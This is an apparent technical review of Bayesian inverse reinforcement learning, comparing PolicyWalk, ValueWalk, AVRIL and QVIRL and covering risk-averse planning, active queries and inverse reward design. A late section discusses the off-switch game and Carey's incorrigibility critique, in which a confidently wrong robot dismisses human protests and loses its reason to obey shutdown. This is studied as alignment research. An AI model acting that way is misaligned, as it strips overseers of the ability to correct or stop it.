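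n² d² A² e^(2B) log(1/ε)

A measures how steeply the logarithm of the density can change. B measures how far that logarithm departs from a concave shape, such as a single smooth hill. A large B allows deep valleys between peaks, and a walk with small steps may take a very long time to cross one.

Ramachandran and Amir use N for both the number of observed actions and the number of states, and obtain B = 2βN R_max/(1 − γ). With R_max = 1/N, the N cancels and B is a constant. A is of order N, so n²d²A² is of order N² × 1/N² × N² = N², as in the theorem.

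They add that such small rewards are "not really a restriction", because multiplying all the rewards by a constant afterwards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The likelihood does change, however, unless β changes too. Suppose the rewards really lie between −1 and 1. Dividing them by N divides every Q* by N, so the action probabilities stay the same only if β becomes Nβ. Then

B = 2(Nβ) × N × (1/N) / (1 − γ) = 2βN / (1 − γ)

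and the bound on the number of steps becomes

O( β²N⁴/(1 − γ)² × exp(4βN/(1 − γ)) × log(1/ε) )

This bound is exponential in N and identical to the bound without rescaling. With β = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the exponential factor is e^(8N), which exceeds 10³⁴ for ten states and ten observations.

If β stays at 0.2 while the rewards shrink, the theorem holds but covers only demonstrators whose behaviour reveals very little. With 100 states, no two Q-values can differ by more than 0.2, so a demonstrator with two actions picks the better one at most 51 percent of the time. Under the printed posterior, 100 observations can make one reward function at most about 55 times as probable as another. Restoring the sum over actions that the 2007 formula leaves out at most doubles B, so it neither fixes this limitation nor makes it much worse.

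An exponential upper bound leaves open whether PolicyWalk is fast or slow, so users have to check, for instance by comparing runs from different starting points.

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, found that a large β can give quite similar candidates extremely different likelihoods, which traps the search at a local peak. They infer reward machines, small diagrams of states and transitions that let a reward depend on what happened earlier. For example, reaching the office may earn a reward only if the agent has already picked up coffee. Averaging two such diagrams has no clear meaning, so Topper and colleagues search for the single most probable one using simulated annealing, which flattens the differences in likelihood at first and gradually restores them.

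### Keeping only the most probable reward

Choi and Kim prefer the most probable reward even where averaging is possible. Their example is a chain of five states with γ = 0.9. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the optimal policy always tries to move right. The observer sees this choice in every state and has to infer only the two end rewards. Choi and Kim centre the priors on the true values and then restrict the rewards to between 0 and 1. A policy planned from the posterior mean still chooses to stay at the left end, while the most probable reward gives the correct policy.

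This objection is weaker than it looks, because the rewards that make a given policy optimal form a convex set, so the average of any points in the set also lies in it. The posterior mean can fall outside the set only if the likelihood gives weight to reward functions under which the demonstrator's choices are suboptimal, as it should if the demonstrator may have made mistakes. An observer who is sure the demonstrator made no mistakes should use a larger β. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy planned from the posterior mean has the highest expected value under the posterior.

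The most probable reward is easier to compute. Choi and Kim search for it by gradient ascent on the posterior, and store the optimal policy for each region of reward functions they have already visited. Reusing these policies made the method 1.5 to 4.2 times faster. The search can end at a local maximum, but in their grid worlds it took much less computing time than sampling, which produced no results in the two set-ups with the most reward weights.

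They write that their estimate was consistently closer to the true weights than the posterior mean was, and that it led to a higher-value policy. Their results support this for the correct Gaussian prior, in all four set-ups where both methods finished. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean was closer to the true weights in all four, and its policy was better in one. In a simulated car race, though, an apprentice using the posterior mean took 33 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 25 for one using the most probable reward and 20 for the demonstrator.

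Representing the posterior by a single point discards its uncertainty. In the earlier example with standard normal priors and unlimited data, the point would give the left room a reward of 0.5 and omit the standard deviation of 0.71.

### Rewards as functions of features

The methods so far treat the reward of each state as a separate number, or add up a few features with fixed weights. In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, let the reward be an almost arbitrary smooth function of the features. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points are jointly normal. A kernel specifies how strongly two values vary together:

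k(x, x′) = b exp(−½ Σᵢ λᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

States with similar features get similar rewards, and the weight λᵢ sets how much a difference in feature i matters. The method learns these weights along with the rewards, so it can discover that some features are irrelevant. To save computation, it learns the rewards u of a small set of states and interpolates the rest:

r = K(all, chosen) K(chosen, chosen)⁻¹ u

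Here each K is a table of kernel values between two sets of states.

A Gaussian process also gives a variance for each interpolated reward. Levine and colleagues set this variance to zero and then search for the most probable u and λ, so the output is again a single reward function. They suggest that later work could use the variance to avoid states whose rewards are uncertain.

The flexible form worked well on rules that a weighted sum cannot express. In a driving simulator, for example, the demonstrator drove as fast as possible but, near police vehicles, slowed to at most twice the speed of traffic. Levine and colleagues found a modest improvement over earlier methods on the highways used for training and a large one on new highways. They deliberately chose tasks that favour nonlinear methods, and they expect older methods to do about as well when someone has already found the right features.

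### Estimating the likelihood from other tasks

KD-BIRL, the kernel-density method of Mandyam and colleagues, avoids planning during inference by using demonstrations from other tasks whose reward functions are already known. To estimate how likely an action is under a candidate reward r, it averages over these examples:

P̂(s,a|r) = Σⱼ wⱼ(r) K(distance from (s,a) to (sⱼ,aⱼ))

K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when example j shows a similar state and action. The weights wⱼ(r) add up to one and are largest for examples with reward functions close to r. In the two-room building, suppose demonstrators with rewards close to (1,0) made 100 recorded choices, 86 of them left. The observer can then estimate the probability of going left under (1,0) as about 0.86 without computing Q*. The method is amortised, meaning that after one large initial effort, every later evaluation takes little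 computation.

The result is a full posterior, but its accuracy depends on having known reward functions near every plausible candidate. In a 5-by-5 grid, the posterior mean correctly put the highest reward in the top right corner but gave wrong rewards to some other states. Supplying enough known reward functions quickly becomes impractical as the number of rewards grows, so for larger problems Mandyam and colleagues infer a few feature weights instead. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, they compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features. With fewer than 1,000 demonstrated steps from the new task, policies planned from KD-BIRL's samples lost less value than those from AVRIL, a faster approximation described below.

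Mandyam and colleagues also cite KD-BIRL's narrower posteriors in a 2-by-2 grid as an advantage. A narrow posterior is better only if the data justify it, and behaviour alone can seldom determine the reward of every state.

### Sampling Q-values and deducing rewards

Planning is slow because it goes from rewards to Q*. The opposite direction takes a single step, since the Bellman equation rearranges to

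R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q*(s′,a′)

Computing rewards from Q* is easier than computing Q* from rewards, because Q* appears on both sides of the Bellman equation. Given Q*, an algorithm finds the Q-value of the best action in each possible next state, averages these values, and subtracts the discounted average from the current Q-value. If the left room has a value of 10, going left from the hall has a Q-value of 9, and the discount factor is 0.9, the reward in the hall is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 and the reward in the left room is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. When rewards may depend on actions, every table of Q-values is the Q* of exactly one reward function, so a search over Q-values covers every possible reward function.

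ValueWalk, introduced by Bajgar and colleagues in 2024, proposes a table of Q-values at each sampling step and uses them directly in the Boltzmann likelihood. It then computes the rewards from the Q-values, evaluates their prior, and accepts or rejects the Q-values and rewards together. If rewards depend only on the state, it samples state values instead.

The prior needs a correction because equal volumes of Q-values do not always correspond to equal volumes of rewards. The correction factor is the determinant of I − γP, where P gives the probability of each next state and action under the policy that the Q-values imply. In the two-room building, where ValueWalk would sample state values, the factor is 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 whichever room is better, so it cancels. In other environments the factor can change with the policy, but Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made no significant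 difference in practice.

ValueWalk's calculation is simple enough that it can also compute the slope of the posterior, so it can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method moves the current sample like a ball rolling over a landscape and can travel far without entering improbable regions. Bajgar and colleagues measured the seconds needed per effective sample, a count that adjusts for the similarity of successive samples. To separate the effects of the two improvements, they also ran PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

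| Seconds per effective sample | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian method | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk was about 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. The Hamiltonian method accounts for a factor of 13 of this speedup, and working with Q-values accounts for a factor of 24. On the smallest grid, the posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk did not differ significantly in statistical tests.

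These samples capture features of the posterior that a simpler representation can miss. In the nine-state grid, the demonstrator headed for a corner where the run ended. That corner could have a positive reward, or a mildly negative one if the other states were worse. The rewards were therefore tightly correlated, and several had lopsided distributions that no normal curve could match.

ValueWalk also works with continuous states, such as the position and speed of a simulated spacecraft, by sampling the parameters of a small neural network that represents Q*. With continuous states, each run took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

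### AVRIL: a distribution tied to one set of Q-values

AVRIL is an example of variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimisation. The user picks a convenient family of distributions, usually normal ones, and an algorithm adjusts the mean and variance to bring them as close as possible to the posterior. The standard objective for a distribution q over rewards is

average of log P(D|r) under q − KL(q ‖ prior)

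The first term is higher when q favours rewards that explain the demonstrations. The second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much q differs from the prior. If q could be any distribution, the q that maximises the objective would be the exact posterior.

The first term still requires Q* for every reward function that q considers plausible. Chan and van der Schaar avoid this by training two neural networks together. One gives a mean and variance for each reward, and the other gives a single set of Q-values. For each recorded step from (s,a) to (s′,a′), AVRIL maximises

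log P(a|s) − KL(q(R(s,a)) ‖ prior) + λ log q(Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′))

The first term alone is behavioural cloning. The last term links the networks by making the reward implied by the Q-values likely under q. Chan and van der Schaar call using one Q-function for a whole distribution of rewards "theoretically suspect", but it removes the repeated planning and lets the method learn from medical records without access to the environment.

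The drawback is that λ, rather than the data, can determine the uncertainty. Suppose the prior for a reward is standard normal and the Q-values imply a reward of 0. The sum of the last two terms is then highest when the variance of q is 1 − λ. The variance stays at its prior value when λ = 0 and shrinks to zero as λ approaches 1, no matter how informative the demonstration was.

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues saw this sensitivity in a 3-by-3 grid, using a version of AVRIL that they had adapted to known transition probabilities. With λ = 0.1, the result was essentially the prior. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five states where it should have been between 40 and 64, and with λ = 0.5, nearly all the uncertainty disappeared. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives no rule for choosing λ.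 *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that AVRIL's uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for choosing which demonstrations to request.

### QVIRL: a distribution over Q-values

QVIRL, which Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues published in August 2026, combines variational inference with ValueWalk's approach of working from Q-values to rewards. It fits a joint normal distribution to the optimal Q-values and derives the reward distribution from it. For each state and action, a neural network outputs the mean and standard deviation of Q*, plus a short list of numbers called an embedding. Q-values with similar embeddings are strongly correlated. These correlations are essential because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged, so the observer can be very unsure of each Q-value but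 almost certain of the differences between them.

To deduce the rewards, QVIRL needs the maximum Q-value in the next state, and the maximum of several normal variables is not normal. It uses an approximation published by Charles Clark in 1961. For two normal variables with means μ₁ and μ₂, the mean of the larger one is

μ₁Φ(ν) + μ₂Φ(−ν) + ωφ(ν), where ν = (μ₁ − μ₂)/ω

Here ω is the standard deviation of their difference, φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. A similar formula gives the variance. Clark's method treats the maximum of the first two Q-values as normal, then takes the maximum of that and the next action's Q-value, and repeats this until it has included every action. For two independent Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the larger has a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.83. A simpler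 version of QVIRL uses only the action with the highest mean, which here would give a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It therefore undervalues the next state and overestimates the current reward, though Bajgar and colleagues found that it worked well in most cases.

The Boltzmann likelihood also has no exact average over normally distributed Q-values. QVIRL uses an approximation that shrinks the gap between two actions when the gap is uncertain:

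β(μₐ − μ_b) / √(1 + 3β²v/π²)

In this formula, v is the variance of the gap between the two Q-values. In the two-room building with β = 0.2 and a gap of 9, the probability of going left is 0.86 if the gap is certain. If the gap's standard deviation is also 9, the probability falls to 0.78.

QVIRL then maximises the logarithms of these averaged probabilities, minus the divergence of the rewards from their prior. The standard variational objective takes the logarithm before averaging, and the order matters when there are many demonstrations. Suppose unlimited data show that the demonstrator goes left 86 percent of the time, with the same β and standard normal priors for both rooms. The exact posterior puts all its probability on the left room being worth 1 more than the right. But a distribution for this difference with mean 1.4 and standard deviation 1.0 also gives an average probability of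 86 percent, and it is closer to the prior. QVIRL's objective is therefore higher for this distribution, so the method would leave the difference uncertain however much data arrived.

### Are the credible intervals right?

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL and AVRIL on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, using 5,000 samples from ValueWalk as the reference. Each method received five demonstrations of at most five steps, with β = 2. The researchers counted how often the true rewards and the demonstrator's true action probabilities fell within the 90 percent credible intervals, which should contain the true value with probability 0.9.

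| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside their 90% intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Action probabilities inside their 90% intervals | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Average log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward distribution | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |

QVIRL's intervals were about the right width, but AVRIL's were far too narrow, even though Bajgar and colleagues had used separate grids to choose the λ that brought AVRIL closest to ValueWalk.

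The coverage of the rewards is a weak test because the researchers drew the true rewards from the same prior that the methods assumed. A method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also score 90 percent. If its stated spread of 3 is a standard deviation, the prior would have an average log density of about −2.52, only slightly worse than ValueWalk's. With at most 25 observed actions for 64 states, the exact posterior cannot be far from the prior in most of the grid.

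Policies planned with the posterior mean give better evidence that QVIRL learned something useful. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal one 100, QVIRL scored 71, ValueWalk 75 and AVRIL −22. QVIRL's distribution can also be used to plan cautious policies and choose new demonstrations, although results from the cautious policies suggest that it represents extreme outcomes less accurately than typical ones.

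These tests check the computation but not the model of the demonstrator, because the simulated demonstrators followed the Boltzmann rule exactly and the methods were given the true β. In a separate experiment with wrong values of β, Bajgar and colleagues found it safer to underestimate β slightly than to overestimate it. They suggest that future work infer β together with the Q-values.

They also trained QVIRL on two Atari video games from raw pixels, which they describe as a first for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. QVIRL and IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns a single set of Q-values, each learned from 20 recorded games.

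| | Pong: score | Pong: log-likelihood of new actions | Space Invaders: score | Space Invaders: log-likelihood of new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

QVIRL played about as well as IQ-Learn and predicted the demonstrator's actions much better than the other methods. Part of that advantage may come from averaging over its uncertainty, which makes its predictions less extreme, while the other methods used single Q-values or their equivalent. Both games have six actions, so guessing uniformly would give a log-likelihood of −1.79 per action. If the reported log-likelihoods are averages per action, even QVIRL's predictions were overconfident. No exact posterior is available for comparison in these games, so the good calibration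 in small grids may not carry over to them.

In continuous environments, QVIRL learns its distribution only where it has data. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding other recorded steps, for example from the apprentice's own attempts, so that the distribution also covers places the demonstrator never visited. They also have to choose a weight for the prior, which partly determines the width of the posterior, because Bayes' rule no longer determines that weight when the algorithm compares rewards with the prior only at sampled steps. The normal distribution is also a limitation, since some of the exact reward posteriors in their 3-by-3 grid were visibly skewed.

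## Choosing a policy under reward uncertainty

An apprentice with a posterior over rewards must choose one policy, but the reward functions in the posterior may have different optimal policies. Ramachandran and Amir proposed averaging the reward functions state by state and planning as if the average were the true reward. They proved (Theorem 3) that the resulting policy minimises the expected policy loss, where policy loss is the value lost by not following the optimal policy for the true reward.

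### The mean-reward theorem

For a fixed policy π, value is linear in the rewards:

V^π(s,r) = Σₛ′ w(s′) r(s′)

The weight w(s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows π. It depends on the policy and the environment but not on the rewards. Writing r̄ for the posterior mean of the rewards,

E[V^π(s,r)] = Σₛ′ w(s′) r̄(s′) = V^π(s,r̄)

The optimal policy for r̄ therefore has the highest expected value from every starting state at once. Adding up the losses over all states and taking the expectation gives

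E[Σₛ (V*(s,r) − V^π(s,r))] = Σₛ E[V*(s,r)] − Σₛ V^π(s,r̄)

The first sum on the right does not involve π, and the optimal policy for r̄ maximizes the second. This proves the theorem for the summed loss. The apprentice therefore only has to solve one planning problem, instead of comparing policies across thousands of sampled reward functions.

Ramachandran and Amir also claim that the same policy minimises the expected loss for every norm p, where the loss is the p-th root of the sum of the state losses raised to the power p. Setting p = 1 gives the sum, p = 2 gives the Euclidean length, and a very large p gives roughly the largest loss in any state. They prove that the policy has the highest expected value in every state, but assert the rest without proof. The unproved step fails when p is above 1, because powers and roots are not linear.

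In a simple example, an agent chooses between actions A and B in each of two separate buildings, and two reward functions are equally likely. Action A loses 1 in each building under the first reward function, and action B loses 1 in each building under the second.

| Policy | Losses under the first reward | Losses under the second reward | Expected sum | Expected Euclidean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
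| A, A | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| A, B | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two policies have the same mean return but different Euclidean losses. Suppose instead that choosing B in the first building or A in the second loses 1.1 when it is the wrong choice. The optimal policy for the mean reward is then to choose A in the first building and B in the second, which has an expected sum of losses of 1, compared with 1.05 for choosing A in both. Its expected Euclidean loss is still 1, but choosing A in both reduces that loss to 0.74. The mean-optimal policy is therefore worse by the Euclidean measure, so the theorem is false for p = 2.

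The error matters little in practice. An apprentice usually starts in one state, or in a random state with known probabilities, so its expected loss is a weighted average over starting states. Ramachandran and Amir's experiments also measured the summed loss.

### What the average leaves out

Suppose the builder adds a third room to the two-room building. The hall and the left room have known rewards of 0 and 1. The apprentice's posterior gives the third room a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, for a mean of 1.3. Planning for the mean reward sends the apprentice into the third room, for an expected return of 11.7 instead of the 9 available in the left room. But the return has a one in ten chance of being −45. The mean reward function omits this possibility because it assigns the third room a single reward of 1.3.

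Behaviour reveals little about states that the demonstrator never visits, so the posterior's extremes often come from the prior, and the apprentice can't rely on them. This weakens one argument for optimising the mean reward, which is that a separate penalty for risk counts harm twice because the reward already measures how bad each outcome is.

The right amount of caution also depends on the task. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, contrast a self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object in the road with a vacuum cleaner that encounters an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should slow down or change lanes, while the vacuum cleaner can probably carry on.

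Two measures of risk from finance make this precise. The value at risk at level α is the highest return that a policy reaches with probability at least α. The conditional value at risk is the average return in the worst 1 − α of cases. With α = 0.9, the third room has a value at risk of 18, because the return is 18 nine times in ten. It ranks above the left room by this measure, and the possible return of −45 does not affect the ranking. Its conditional value at risk is −45, the return in the remaining tenth of cases.

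### Bounding what a policy could lose

Value at risk is still useful for checking an existing policy. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Daniel Brown and Scott Niekum sample reward functions from the posterior and compute how much the policy loses under each. They sort the losses and take a high quantile, moving slightly further up the list to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 samples, a 95 percent confidence bound on the 95th percentile is the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th. This correction assumes the samples are independent, but PolicyWalk's samples are not, so the bound deserves less than 95 percent confidence unless the samples are widely spaced.

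They tested the method on 200 random 9-by-9 grids, fixing the size of the reward weights so that losses had a fixed scale. With one demonstration, the bound exceeded the true loss by 0.94 on average and held in 98 percent of trials. An earlier theoretical bound by Syed and Schapire was off by 143 with one demonstration and would have required 23,146 demonstrations to come as close.

In a simulated driving task, Brown and Niekum ranked three policies using one demonstration of safe driving. One policy avoided collisions, one ignored other cars and one tried to hit them. Their bound, which uses the posterior over reward functions, put the policies in the right order. A bound based on the worst possible reward function ranked the safe policy last, because that policy stayed in the right-hand lane and the demonstrator had not.

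The bound's accuracy depends on how well the likelihood describes the demonstrator's behavior. When demonstrators took a random action 20 percent of the time, values of β above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds. With β = 50, the method treated mistakes as deliberate choices and often underestimated the loss.

### Planning with caution

Choosing the policy with the best value at risk is much harder than checking one, since the problem is NP-hard. Brown and colleagues therefore use conditional value at risk and maximise a mixture:

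λ × expected return + (1 − λ) × conditional value at risk

Setting λ = 1 gives the policy for the mean reward, and λ = 0 gives the most cautious policy. In the three-room building with α = 0.9, the apprentice enters the third room only if λ is above about 0.95.

The mixture turns into a linear programme, which computers solve quickly. The unknowns are the discounted numbers of times that the apprentice takes each action in each state, and the return under any sampled reward function is linear in them. The conditional value at risk is the highest value, over all thresholds σ, of

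σ − E[max(σ − return, 0)] / (1 − α)

This expression penalises only returns below the threshold, and a linear programme can handle it with one extra variable per sample.

A cautious policy may choose at random. If the left and right rooms are equally likely to be the one worth 1, with the other worth 0, always going left returns either 9 or 0. Tossing a coin gives an expected return of 4.5 under both reward functions, so it does better than always going left in the worse half of cases. Brown and colleagues found similar random choices in a factory example where the cost of not replacing ageing parts was uncertain. The mean-reward policy never replaced the parts, while the most cautious policy sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages of ageing and always replaced them in the fourth.

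Caution can apply either to the apprentice's own return or to its return relative to the demonstrator's. In another of their examples, the demonstrator walked only on white cells, which left the penalty for red cells unclear. An apprentice that maximised its own return in the worst 5 percent of cases took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might carry a penalty too. One that maximised its return relative to the demonstrator's avoided red cells entirely. The relative measure has an advantage when the environment is unchanged, because potential shaping adds the same unknowable amount to every policy's return and subtracting the demonstrator's return removes it.

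*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to continuous states and actions. Inferring the posterior remains the harder part. Bajgar and colleagues compared mean and cautious policies on the 100 random grids they had used to test QVIRL. They scored every policy under the true reward and under ValueWalk's samples from the posterior.

| Policy | Return under true reward | Expected return under posterior | Average of worst 10% under posterior |
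|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Truly optimal | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

Scores are scaled from 0 (random) to 100 (optimal) under the true reward, so scores under the posterior can exceed 100. With ValueWalk's samples, the cautious policy scored 2.2 points higher than the mean policy in the worst cases but 4.4 lower on average. With QVIRL, it scored 0.7 higher in the worst cases and 16.8 lower on average. With AVRIL, the cautious policy did better on every measure, perhaps because caution limits the harm from a badly estimated mean.

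The truly optimal policy scores lowest among the good policies under the posterior. The demonstrations left most states unvisited, and the posterior assigns substantial probability to negative rewards there. The optimal policy passes through such states because their true rewards justify it. An apprentice that does not know those rewards would be taking a risk by doing the same, so the low score does not mean the posterior is faulty.

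### Asking for the right demonstration

An apprentice may be able to ask for more demonstrations instead of acting cautiously. In active learning, it chooses the query, usually a state from which the demonstrator should act, to make the answer as helpful as possible.

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents ActiveVaR, a rule that applies the bound on policy loss to each possible starting state and has the apprentice ask for help where the bound is highest. The apprentice stops asking once every bound falls below a chosen threshold, so the user knows when it has seen enough. On random 8-by-8 grids, ActiveVaR reduced the loss faster than random queries or an earlier rule based on uncertainty about the demonstrator's policy. In a second test, the apprentice showed its own attempts and the simulated teacher marked the good and bad parts. The apprentice learned more per query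 with a rival rule, but that rule took 866 seconds to choose each query, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

The other main approach chooses the query with the highest expected information gain:

average over rewards r and answers τ of log [P(τ|r) / P(τ)]

This is the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward. With the four equally likely reward functions from the earlier two-room calculation and β = 0.2, the observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, and watching one run from the hall removes about 0.2 bits on average.

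Information gain differs from uncertainty about what the demonstrator will do next. If the observer already knows that the demonstrator likes both rooms equally, the observer can't predict the next action, but seeing it teaches the observer nothing. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that choosing queries by unpredictability can make a learner fail. One of its test grids contains a jail, which no agent can leave and where all actions are equally good. A 2023 rule that favors unpredictable actions selected the jail for every query, so the learner gained no useful information. With either of two rules based on information gain, the learner found an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 trials.

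One of those rules is designed to gain information about the reward, following *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which adapted information gain to whole trajectories. The other, PAC-EIG, is designed to gain information about where the apprentice's policy is wrong. These goals can differ, because an apprentice that already avoids lava doesn't improve its policy by learning exactly how bad lava is.

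PAC-EIG has the first bound, for demonstrators who make mistakes, on the expected number of queries needed before the apprentice's loss is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound is extremely loose: for a grid of 100 cells with four moves in each, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it comes to more than a trillion queries. In an experiment on grids of that size, a variant that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the standard within 50 queries. Plain PAC-EIG did about as well there as ActiveVaR, a 2018 rule that is less well understood. On smaller grids where the agent could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched both information-based rules.

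All of these rules need a reliable posterior. When Bajgar and colleagues used information gain to choose up to 30 queries, QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 queries. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task, QVIRL did much better with either information gain or ActiveVaR than with random queries.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes choosing the feedback with the largest guaranteed gain, whatever the answer is. This rule requires no posterior, but even it cannot reveal the reward of the hall in the original two-room building.

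### Treating a written reward as evidence

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, have a further reason to keep the whole posterior. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposed that an AI system's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. Bajgar and colleagues describe Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning followed by apprenticeship learning as one way to put these principles into practice. The prior represents the system's initial uncertainty about human preferences, and the demonstrations are the human behaviour it learns from.

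A reward function that a designer writes down can be evidence too. *Inverse Reward Design* starts from the observation that designers have particular training situations in mind and check that the reward works there. The method therefore assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward function r̃ if it leads to good behaviour in training, as measured by the true reward r:

P(r̃|r) ∝ exp(β × return under r of the behaviour that r̃ produces in training)

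Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over r. Suppose a designer tests a robot in the original two-room building and writes a reward of 1 for the left room and 0 for everything else. The robot goes left, as intended. If the hall later gains a "stay" action, a robot that treats the written reward as the true reward will assume the hall is worth 0. Under inverse reward design, the 0 carries no information about the hall, because any other number would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot remains as uncertain about the hall's reward as it was under its prior.

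The 2017 method plans cautiously with this posterior. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to do this, such as maximising the worst-case reward of each state or of the whole trajectory. Brown and colleagues object that such planning can be far too cautious. In their example, a robot never crosses a new patch of red flooring because it might be lava. It is often better to ask the designer, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) does by having the designer compare candidate reward functions.

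### Deferring because of uncertainty

Uncertainty can also give an AI system a reason to let people stop it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this in 2016 as the off-switch game. Suppose a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U, which the person knows and the robot does not. Switching itself off is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth E[U] in expectation. If the robot proposes the action and lets the person decide, the person allows it only when U is positive, so deferring is worth

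E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than E[U] or 0

The advantage depends on how uncertain the robot is. In the table, U has a normal distribution with mean 1, so acting without asking is worth 1. The robot would do better to act alone if the person's rate of mistaken decisions is above the figure in the last column.

| Standard deviation of U | Value of deferring to a person who is always right | Highest tolerable error rate |
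|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.08 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1.004 | 0.4% |

As the posterior narrows, the robot has less reason to defer to people. This is harmless if the robot is confident because it is right. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey objected that errors in the robot's model can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command when people most need it to obey. For example, a robot that watched the ten visitors with the outdated floor plan would put the odds that they like the right room at 66 million to 1, so it would attribute a visitor's protest to human error.

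One reply is that a protest is also evidence. If the robot assumes that people protest by mistake 1 percent of the time and fail to protest when they should 1 percent of the time, each protest shifts the odds by a factor of 99. Four protests would overturn even this conclusion, provided that the robot treats them as independent and that its prior gives the true reward function some probability, since no number of protests can raise a probability of zero.

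A second reply is that behaviour does not fully reveal the reward function. Even after unlimited demonstrations in the original building, a robot with a broad prior remains unsure about staying in the hall, so it still has a reason to ask when that option first appears. This uncertainty protects people in new situations, but not when the robot has drawn a wrong conclusion about familiar ones.

Designers can also make the model less likely to be confidently wrong, for instance by leaving β uncertain. Carey suggested looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified component. Carey's approach seems safer for shutdown, because deference that comes from a posterior is only as reliable as the prior and likelihood behind it, and a shutdown command matters most when those are wrong.

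### Posteriors over the rewards of language models

Some recent research on language models infers rewards without a posterior. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), for example, fits a single set of reward weights to a model's actions by maximum likelihood. Cai and Yuan (2026) do use a Bayesian method in *X-KD*. They train a small language model to imitate a larger one and add AVRIL's terms to the training objective, so that the small model also learns a distribution over the larger one's rewards. They report better summaries, translations and arithmetic than with two standard methods. These results measure the small model's performance and provide little evidence about whether the inferred rewards or their uncertainty are right.

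*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies similar caution to models that score the steps of a solution. These models are trained on records of which partial solutions led to correct answers, so this is not inverse reinforcement learning. The method keeps several scoring models, weights them by reliability and then shifts weight towards the lower scores. If two equally reliable models give scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the plain average is 0.7, and a moderate shift lowers it to about 0.55. Qiao and colleagues report more accurate scores and better final answers on reasoning problems with images.

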